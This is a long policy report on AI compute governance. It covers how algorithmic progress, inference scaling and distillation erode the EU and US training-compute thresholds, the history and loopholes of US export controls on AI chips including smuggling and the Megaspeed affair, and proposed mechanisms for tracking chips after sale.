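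One of the primer's examples is that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. This overstates the case, because a threshold counts operations rather than parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The example still counts against treating compute as a stand-in for ability, since the model that used more compute performed worse.

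The primer also said in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was wrong for the EU's threshold, because Google's Gemini Ultra had been trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, made an economic argument against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, also from 2024. American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, which works tolerably because banks want to grow. But compute is a cost, so developers already want to use less of it for the same result, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, which is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler wanted.

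Legislators have mostly sided with Heim and Koessler, although California adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. The research has moved closer to Hooker's view. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. They last revised their paper in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, which opened up a way to make models more capable after training.

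Compute thresholds have also proved harder for outsiders to check than the theory suggests. Ritchie (2026) finds that no company has reported the training compute of any of the leading models, according to *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary of an article for Our World in Data. Researchers' estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and for almost all the leading models of the past year, researchers haven't been able to make even a rough estimate. A model estimated at 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be below the EU's threshold or well above the American one. Regulators can demand the real number, but the public has to trust that the right models are covered.

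### How fast the line erodes

Suppose an ability takes C FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that requirement by g every year. After t years it takes C / g^t. An ability that needed 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 when g^t = 10, so:

t = ln(10) / ln(g)

Barnett reports estimates of g from 3 to 60. If g is 3, the tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years. If g is 60, it takes just under seven months, less than the time between most legislatures' annual sessions.

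Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Each year, chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If that held alongside a threefold yearly gain from better methods, a $70 million training run would cost less than $5 million two years later.

In September 2025, fourteen months after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Llama's total and well below the EU's threshold. On an index of ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 and Llama scored below 30. The comparison somewhat overstates the gains from DeepSeek's training methods, because its model could also spend longer reasoning through each question.

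### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates don't all measure the same thing. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes gains from post-training, and measures "catch-up", which is how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability falls once somebody has reached it.

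Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. The pace of catch-up is also more relevant to a fixed threshold, because a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous ability will be achievable below the threshold needs to find the route that uses the least compute, including imitation.

MIRI grouped models by benchmark score and, for each level, drew a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute. The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

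A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median was still 16× per year and the weighted average was 44×. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Both agreed that 3× per year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

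A single study can also produce very different estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. According to Epoch AI, the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a sixfold yearly fall, a second statistical method gives twentyfold, and direct comparison of individual models gives about tenfold, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold. Researchers have few models to work with because companies rarely publish training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

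Some of the measured progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training older and newer designs at various sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the combined gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the extrapolated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

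If that is right, a developer with little compute gains much less from new methods than a developer with a lot, and small runs won't catch up as fast as the headline rates imply. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress.

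| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall (g) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Changes in model design, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.23 | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 | 1 year |
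| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | About 60 | Under 7 months |

Epoch AI's best guess for the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability has an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, so a tenfold fall could take between about seven months and 3.3 years. The top of the range is hard to believe over a long period, because three years of 60-fold yearly falls would reduce a 10^26 FLOP requirement to less than 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which three A100 chips could perform in a week. A tenfold fall every one to two years seems a more sensible basis for planning, though the compute needed for a particular ability could fall much faster.

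*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of running a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is separate from the compute needed to train a model. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

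Cheaper chips and competition between sellers can lower that price even if training a model takes as much compute as before. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes the fall to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't belong in the erosion formula. It shows how quickly more people can afford to use an ability, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

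### More and more models over the same line

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As companies build bigger models and chips get cheaper, a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models eventually covers ordinary ones.

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts the totals for the end of 2028 by projecting how much computing power the world will devote to AI, assuming that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023.

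| Threshold (FLOP) | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Not all of the models counted here would fall under the laws. Some will never be on sale in Europe or the United States, and some generate only images or video. But the database behind the forecast also leaves out many less prominent models. The forecast assumes that training compute keeps growing quickly, whereas Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that continues, the totals will be lower than forecast.

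Even at the low end of the forecast, the number of models above the EU's threshold would more than triple. An office with enough staff to examine 30 models closely would have to spread that staff across 100, and many of the added models would be no more capable than ones that had been on the market for years.

Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but leave more of the efficiently trained models uncovered, and lowering it would do the reverse. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't obvious which way to move it. A regulator that found models just above the threshold to be harmless could reasonably raise it, while one worried about efficient training might lower it.

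Kumar and Manning also test a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. In the median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits a regulator with a fixed budget. But new models could fall below the threshold while being as dangerous as those it once covered. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, a model that only just qualifies this year could be matched next year with a twelfth of the compute then needed to qualify. A moving threshold therefore suits duties that concern the newest models, such as reporting on unfamiliar risks, better than a rule meant to control a particular ability. Both fixed and moving thresholds depend on someone having the power to revise them, which a later section covers.

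### More ability from the same training run

Using more compute at inference can also make a model more capable after its training compute has been counted. A developer can let a reasoning model work through a problem in more steps before it answers, or have it make several attempts and keep the best one.

As a rule of thumb, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. Estimates in the underlying studies range from 0.5 to 1, and even at 0.5 the smaller model would perform like one trained at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 0.7, Llama 3.1 405B would need about four times its usual inference to match a model trained at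 that threshold.

That assumes the model can make good use of the extra time. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a point, and that an older model given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. The gains are largest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Some hacking tasks are of this kind, because an attacker can test whether an exploit works. Extra inference may therefore help most with one of the abilities that worry regulators.

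A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time someone runs the model. A criminal who could afford 10,000 times the usual compute for one attack might not be able to afford it for a thousand attacks. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of inference need a large cluster of chips, governments may already be monitoring that cluster.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on what each customer asked the model to do. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This would cover more of the models that warrant regulation, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

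A developer can also use inference to train the next model, as DeepMind did in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go. In each round, the system played 25,000 games against itself, searching many moves ahead, and then trained on the results so that it could make similar choices with less searching. The next round began with a stronger player. If language models improve in the same way, much of the important computation will go into generating training data. The EU's recital includes this computation, but a threshold based only on pre-training could leave it out.

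Distilling a larger model into a smaller one saves even more training compute. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) identifies distillation as a way for developers to get comparable models while staying below the threshold.

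Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU's recital would require the company to count both, but the sum is still less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The recital doesn't expressly include the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B itself.

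Distillation needs a teacher model, however. Until a model has an ability, there is no output to copy, and the first developer to reach it will often need a training run large enough to cross the threshold. A threshold is therefore better at catching the first model with a dangerous ability than at catching the copies that follow. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, tried to cover copies too by including models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student in this example would cost about $600,000, which is below that limit.

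## Compute supply: export controls on AI chips

Export controls take effect earlier than training thresholds because they limit which companies can get the chips for a large training run. Since October 2022, the United States has used them mainly to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China.

### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to sell. Officials can count chips and calculate their computing power. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity.

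Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, AMD is its main American rival, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A country without access to these companies would have to reproduce several of the world's most difficult manufacturing processes at once.

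The United States can restrict sales of chips that never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, a company needs an American licence to sell certain foreign-made goods if they were produced with American technology or software. TSMC uses such technology, so Washington can block shipments of its chips from Taiwan to China. Lithography machines are harder to control this way, and the United States has relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own exporters.

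Sastry and colleagues also list ways controls on compute can fail. Some specialised military models need little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute that other models need. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

### How a control works

American export controls start with a limit on a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules. A January 2026 rule sets a second limit of 21,000 for chips that may go to China with a licence.

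| Chip | Approximate TPP | Below 4,800 | Below 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | No | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | No | No |

The seller of a covered chip applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A "presumption of denial" means officials refuse unless the applicant gives them an exceptional reason not to. "Case-by-case review" means they weigh each application on its merits.

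The seller must also find out who will use the chips. A buyer in Singapore may have a parent company in Beijing, or may plan to resell the chips to a company that has one. For an H200 sale to China, the buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, according to a January 2026 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

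Someone who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so an illegal $100 million shipment could cost the seller $200 million. It can cut a company off from American exports too, which would be worse than a fine for most technology firms.

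### Closing one gap after another

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both a processing limit and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by lawfully selling the H800 in China, which computed as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. In October 2023, BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion, so the H800 then needed a licence. But the chips already in China kept working, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them.

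Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its processing power was about half the new limit, but its very fast memory made it good at running trained models. In December 2024 the government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, making it harder for Chinese companies to build similar chips.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained under the strictest controls. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, but it would also have limited what countries such as India and Poland could buy.

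After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the replacement was never fully defined and that companies could not tell which parts of the earlier guidance still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

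That uncertainty may have opened a gap in the older controls. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that before then, Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed.

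### From a ban to licensed sales

The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and told the company three months later that it could resume them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in exchange for a 25% cut for the government.

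The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. AMD's MI325X is less than 1% below this limit. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip must also have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and its seller must show that exports won't reduce supply in the United States.

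The testing requirement also helps the government collect its share. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on imports of such chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

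Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. The idea is that Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them and spend less on domestic alternatives. But those companies would also have more computing power to train and run their models, and the policy doesn't require them to stop supporting Chinese chipmakers.

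BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If most of them were comparable to the H200, that would be enough for about seventeen training runs of 50,000 chips each. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

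However, the records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A licence permits a sale but doesn't oblige a Chinese company to buy, and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. The new policy's effect will therefore depend partly on Beijing.

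### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on a cluster of chips in Malaysia and send its data there over the internet, without owning the chips or bringing them into China. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said in December that reports showed Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

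BIS restricted this practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies that buy them there.

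"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. If 760 H200s each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days and would need almost five months to match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The limit is therefore low enough to hinder training a competitive model at one site.

The rule is weaker against companies that only want to run models. It adds up the chips across data centres that work together, which makes it hard to split a training run between sites. But a company could apparently rent 700 H200s in each of ten separate data centres and use them to answer customers' questions, since the sites wouldn't need to work together.

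Enforcement is also harder once the chips are in place. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a data centre that plans to expand with American chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal can be contested.

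The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS will still have to interpret and enforce the rule.

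### The defence bill

Congress is trying to put some of these controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to remove. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips. The House could vote on it within days. The measures are more likely to become law as part of this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

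The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over later exports of advanced chips. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official interviewed in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, would apparently remain under case-by-case review.

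The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. McGuire says that Congress softened the bill, but that it would still prohibit the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

Controls on chips and on chipmaking machines support each other. If the United States blocked only the chips, China would have a strong reason to buy the machines and make its own chips. China could keep buying chips if only the machines were blocked. But allies bear part of the cost, since a ban on selling a Dutch machine takes revenue from a Dutch company. Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains when they were added to the bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

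### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave few records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median figure would be enough for almost three training runs of 50,000 chips each, though smuggled chips usually arrive in small batches for many different buyers.

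Individual smuggling cases can also be large. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, prosecutors unsealed one involving $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls.

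Jensen Huang left his post and returned less than two weeks later. House investigators questioned him privately for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

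In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. He also denies giving Alice Huang confidential information or thinking she was a spy. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer, formed a board committee on export controls and developed software to help detect smuggling. Jensen Huang argues that no company can stop smuggling alone.

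This defence depends heavily on what Nvidia believed. Under American export rules, a seller can "know" something without being certain of it, for instance if it is aware of a high probability and deliberately ignores the signs, so it matters whether the government had warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. Members of both parties want to see evidence of any warnings, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

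Huang's private interview did little to settle the question. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

The critics' objections go beyond Megaspeed. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him. Scott asked whether companies can hold America's most sensitive technology without permanent oversight. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

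Nvidia earns money on each sale, so it has a reason not to look too closely at its customers. Even an honest check at the time of sale can't show where a chip will be a year later, so Congress wants companies to track chips after selling them.

### China's share of compute and its own chips

The controls appear to have left China with much less computing power than the United States. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their database of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. The database covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons to keep their clusters secret. The database also counted clusters by location, so a cluster in Malaysia serving a Chinese company did not count towards China's share.

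China's own factories have not closed the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 that year. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimates that Huawei's output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and about 4% in 2026. McGuire supports the controls, but the main obstacles to Chinese production are well known. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Chinese companies struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory.

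Huawei also got around the controls on manufacturing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained, through intermediaries, more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. Some of Huawei's output therefore came from Taiwan. The US government responded in January 2025 with a rule that presumes advanced chips are restricted if they come from unapproved designers, and the November 2026 rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

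Huawei can still grow quickly from a small base, helped by a guaranteed home market. Huang says that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology, and every Chinese company that switches to Huawei works against that. The controls may therefore limit China's computing power for some years while speeding up the arrival of a supplier that the United States can't control.

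### What the controls have done to the gap between models

The controls have not kept Chinese companies far behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies also release the weights of strong models, so their progress quickly reaches users elsewhere.

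It's hard to tell how large the gap between American and Chinese companies would have been without the controls. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and had more money and more customers. Chinese companies could also stockpile chips before each new rule, rent them abroad and train on the outputs of American models. A small gap could therefore mean that controls on compute don't matter much, or that these controls had too many loopholes.

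Some evidence suggests that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. But scarcity also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to find more efficient methods, and it published many of them, so companies with far more chips could use them too.

The formula for the erosion of a compute threshold can also give a rough estimate of how long a lead in chips lasts, if the tenfold fall is replaced with the fivefold lead that the database suggests. Chinese companies that got no more chips could match today's American models in about 18 months if better methods brought a threefold gain each year, or in about seven months at MIRI's median of 16-fold. New chips would shorten the wait. The seven-month estimate happens to match Epoch AI's average gap, but the match is weak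 evidence because the inputs are so uncertain.

### How long a compute lead lasts

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a lead in compute will eventually be worth very little. They start from an estimated relationship between a model's prediction error, L, and its training compute, C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the error below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above that level, so the first increase makes a large difference and each later one makes less.

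The paper then compares two developers that each start by spending $1,000 on a model. One keeps its spending constant, while the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. By its equations, the difference in their models' error peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, although the richer developer now spends about $336 million on a model.

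Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. The best models that cost users between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models overall on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen. They conclude that limits on total compute, including export controls, may not be enough to keep frontier abilities from spreading.

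Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023) draw a different conclusion from the same kind of progress. They agree that better chips and methods let more developers reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. But the same improvements let the developers with the most compute reach higher performance, which they call the performance effect. If methods become ten times as efficient, a company with 5,000 chips can train what once took 50,000, while a company with 50,000 chips can train what would have taken 500,000 and may discover new abilities first.

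The two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions about whether models approach a fixed target. Gundlach and colleagues assume that all developers train their models to predict the same body of human text, so the leader runs out of room to improve and everyone else catches up. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's account, the leader can keep finding new things that a better model can do, so it can stay ahead even as its older abilities spread.

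Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when models learn from their own synthetic data or by trial and error, because those models can go beyond imitating people. Developers have moved towards such training since 2025, so the case for convergence is weaker than the equations suggest. A small difference between models can also decide a contest. For example, if one side's model finds software flaws slightly faster than the other's can fix them, the first side may win most of the time.

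Both papers imply that export controls can delay a determined rival's progress toward a particular ability but not block it forever. If an American model can help someone make a biological weapon, a Chinese company with a fifth of the compute may need several more months to build a model that can do the same. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for dangerous DNA.

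A country with more chips can also run more copies of its models. With equally good models and equally fast chips, a country with 500,000 chips could run five times as many copies as researchers or hackers as a country with 100,000. Better methods would let both countries run more copies, but the ratio would stay at five to one until the second country got more chips.

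## Compute tracking: following chips after they are sold

An export licence covers the sale of a chip, but the chip keeps working for years afterwards. To track chips after they are sold, a government has to find out where they are, who is using them and how much computation they do. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms for tracking and controlling chips and rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists the mechanisms that matter most for tracking.

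| Method | What it measures | Who reports it | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Size and location of each cluster | Owners of data centres | Expansion plans | Usable now |
| Registry of chips | Each chip's owner, from factory to scrapyard | Chipmakers and owners | Who bought what | Could exist soon |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power | Cloud providers | A customer's budget and pace of work | Exists |
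| Customer checks | Identity, owners, stated purpose | Cloud providers | Investors and business plans | Could exist soon |
| Location checks | Distance from trusted servers | The chip's owner or maker | A company's sites | Could exist soon, in software |
| Metering in hardware | Operations performed | The chip itself | When and how much a company trains | Research |
| Inspection | Chips physically present | Inspectors | Layout and security of a site | Exists |

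The methods that are ready mostly show where chips are and who pays for them. Proving what the chips have computed is much harder.

### Registers of clusters and chips

President Biden's 2023 order made companies report clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, if they also had fast internal connections. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to reach that speed. A cluster of 50,000 could exceed California's training threshold in 60 days, but companies would not have had to report it. The reporting duty ended with the order. A new register would need a new legal basis and probably a lower limit.

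A chip registry would assign each chip an identity at the factory and record every later owner, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Registering chips there is practical because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Resales are harder to track because the registry stays accurate only if every owner reports them. Analysts can already use customs data to spot chips flowing through unlikely countries, but these data cover shipments rather than individual chips.

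Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who argued for governing compute, warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry. A government could use a list of who owns computing power to pressure a critic's company.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, both for billing and to catch fraud. A run on 50,000 chips for 60 days takes 72 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

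Software can also predict the kind of work from power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, they can produce many false alarms. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were AI training, a classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag about 95 jobs, only half of them AI training. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who don't want to be identified.

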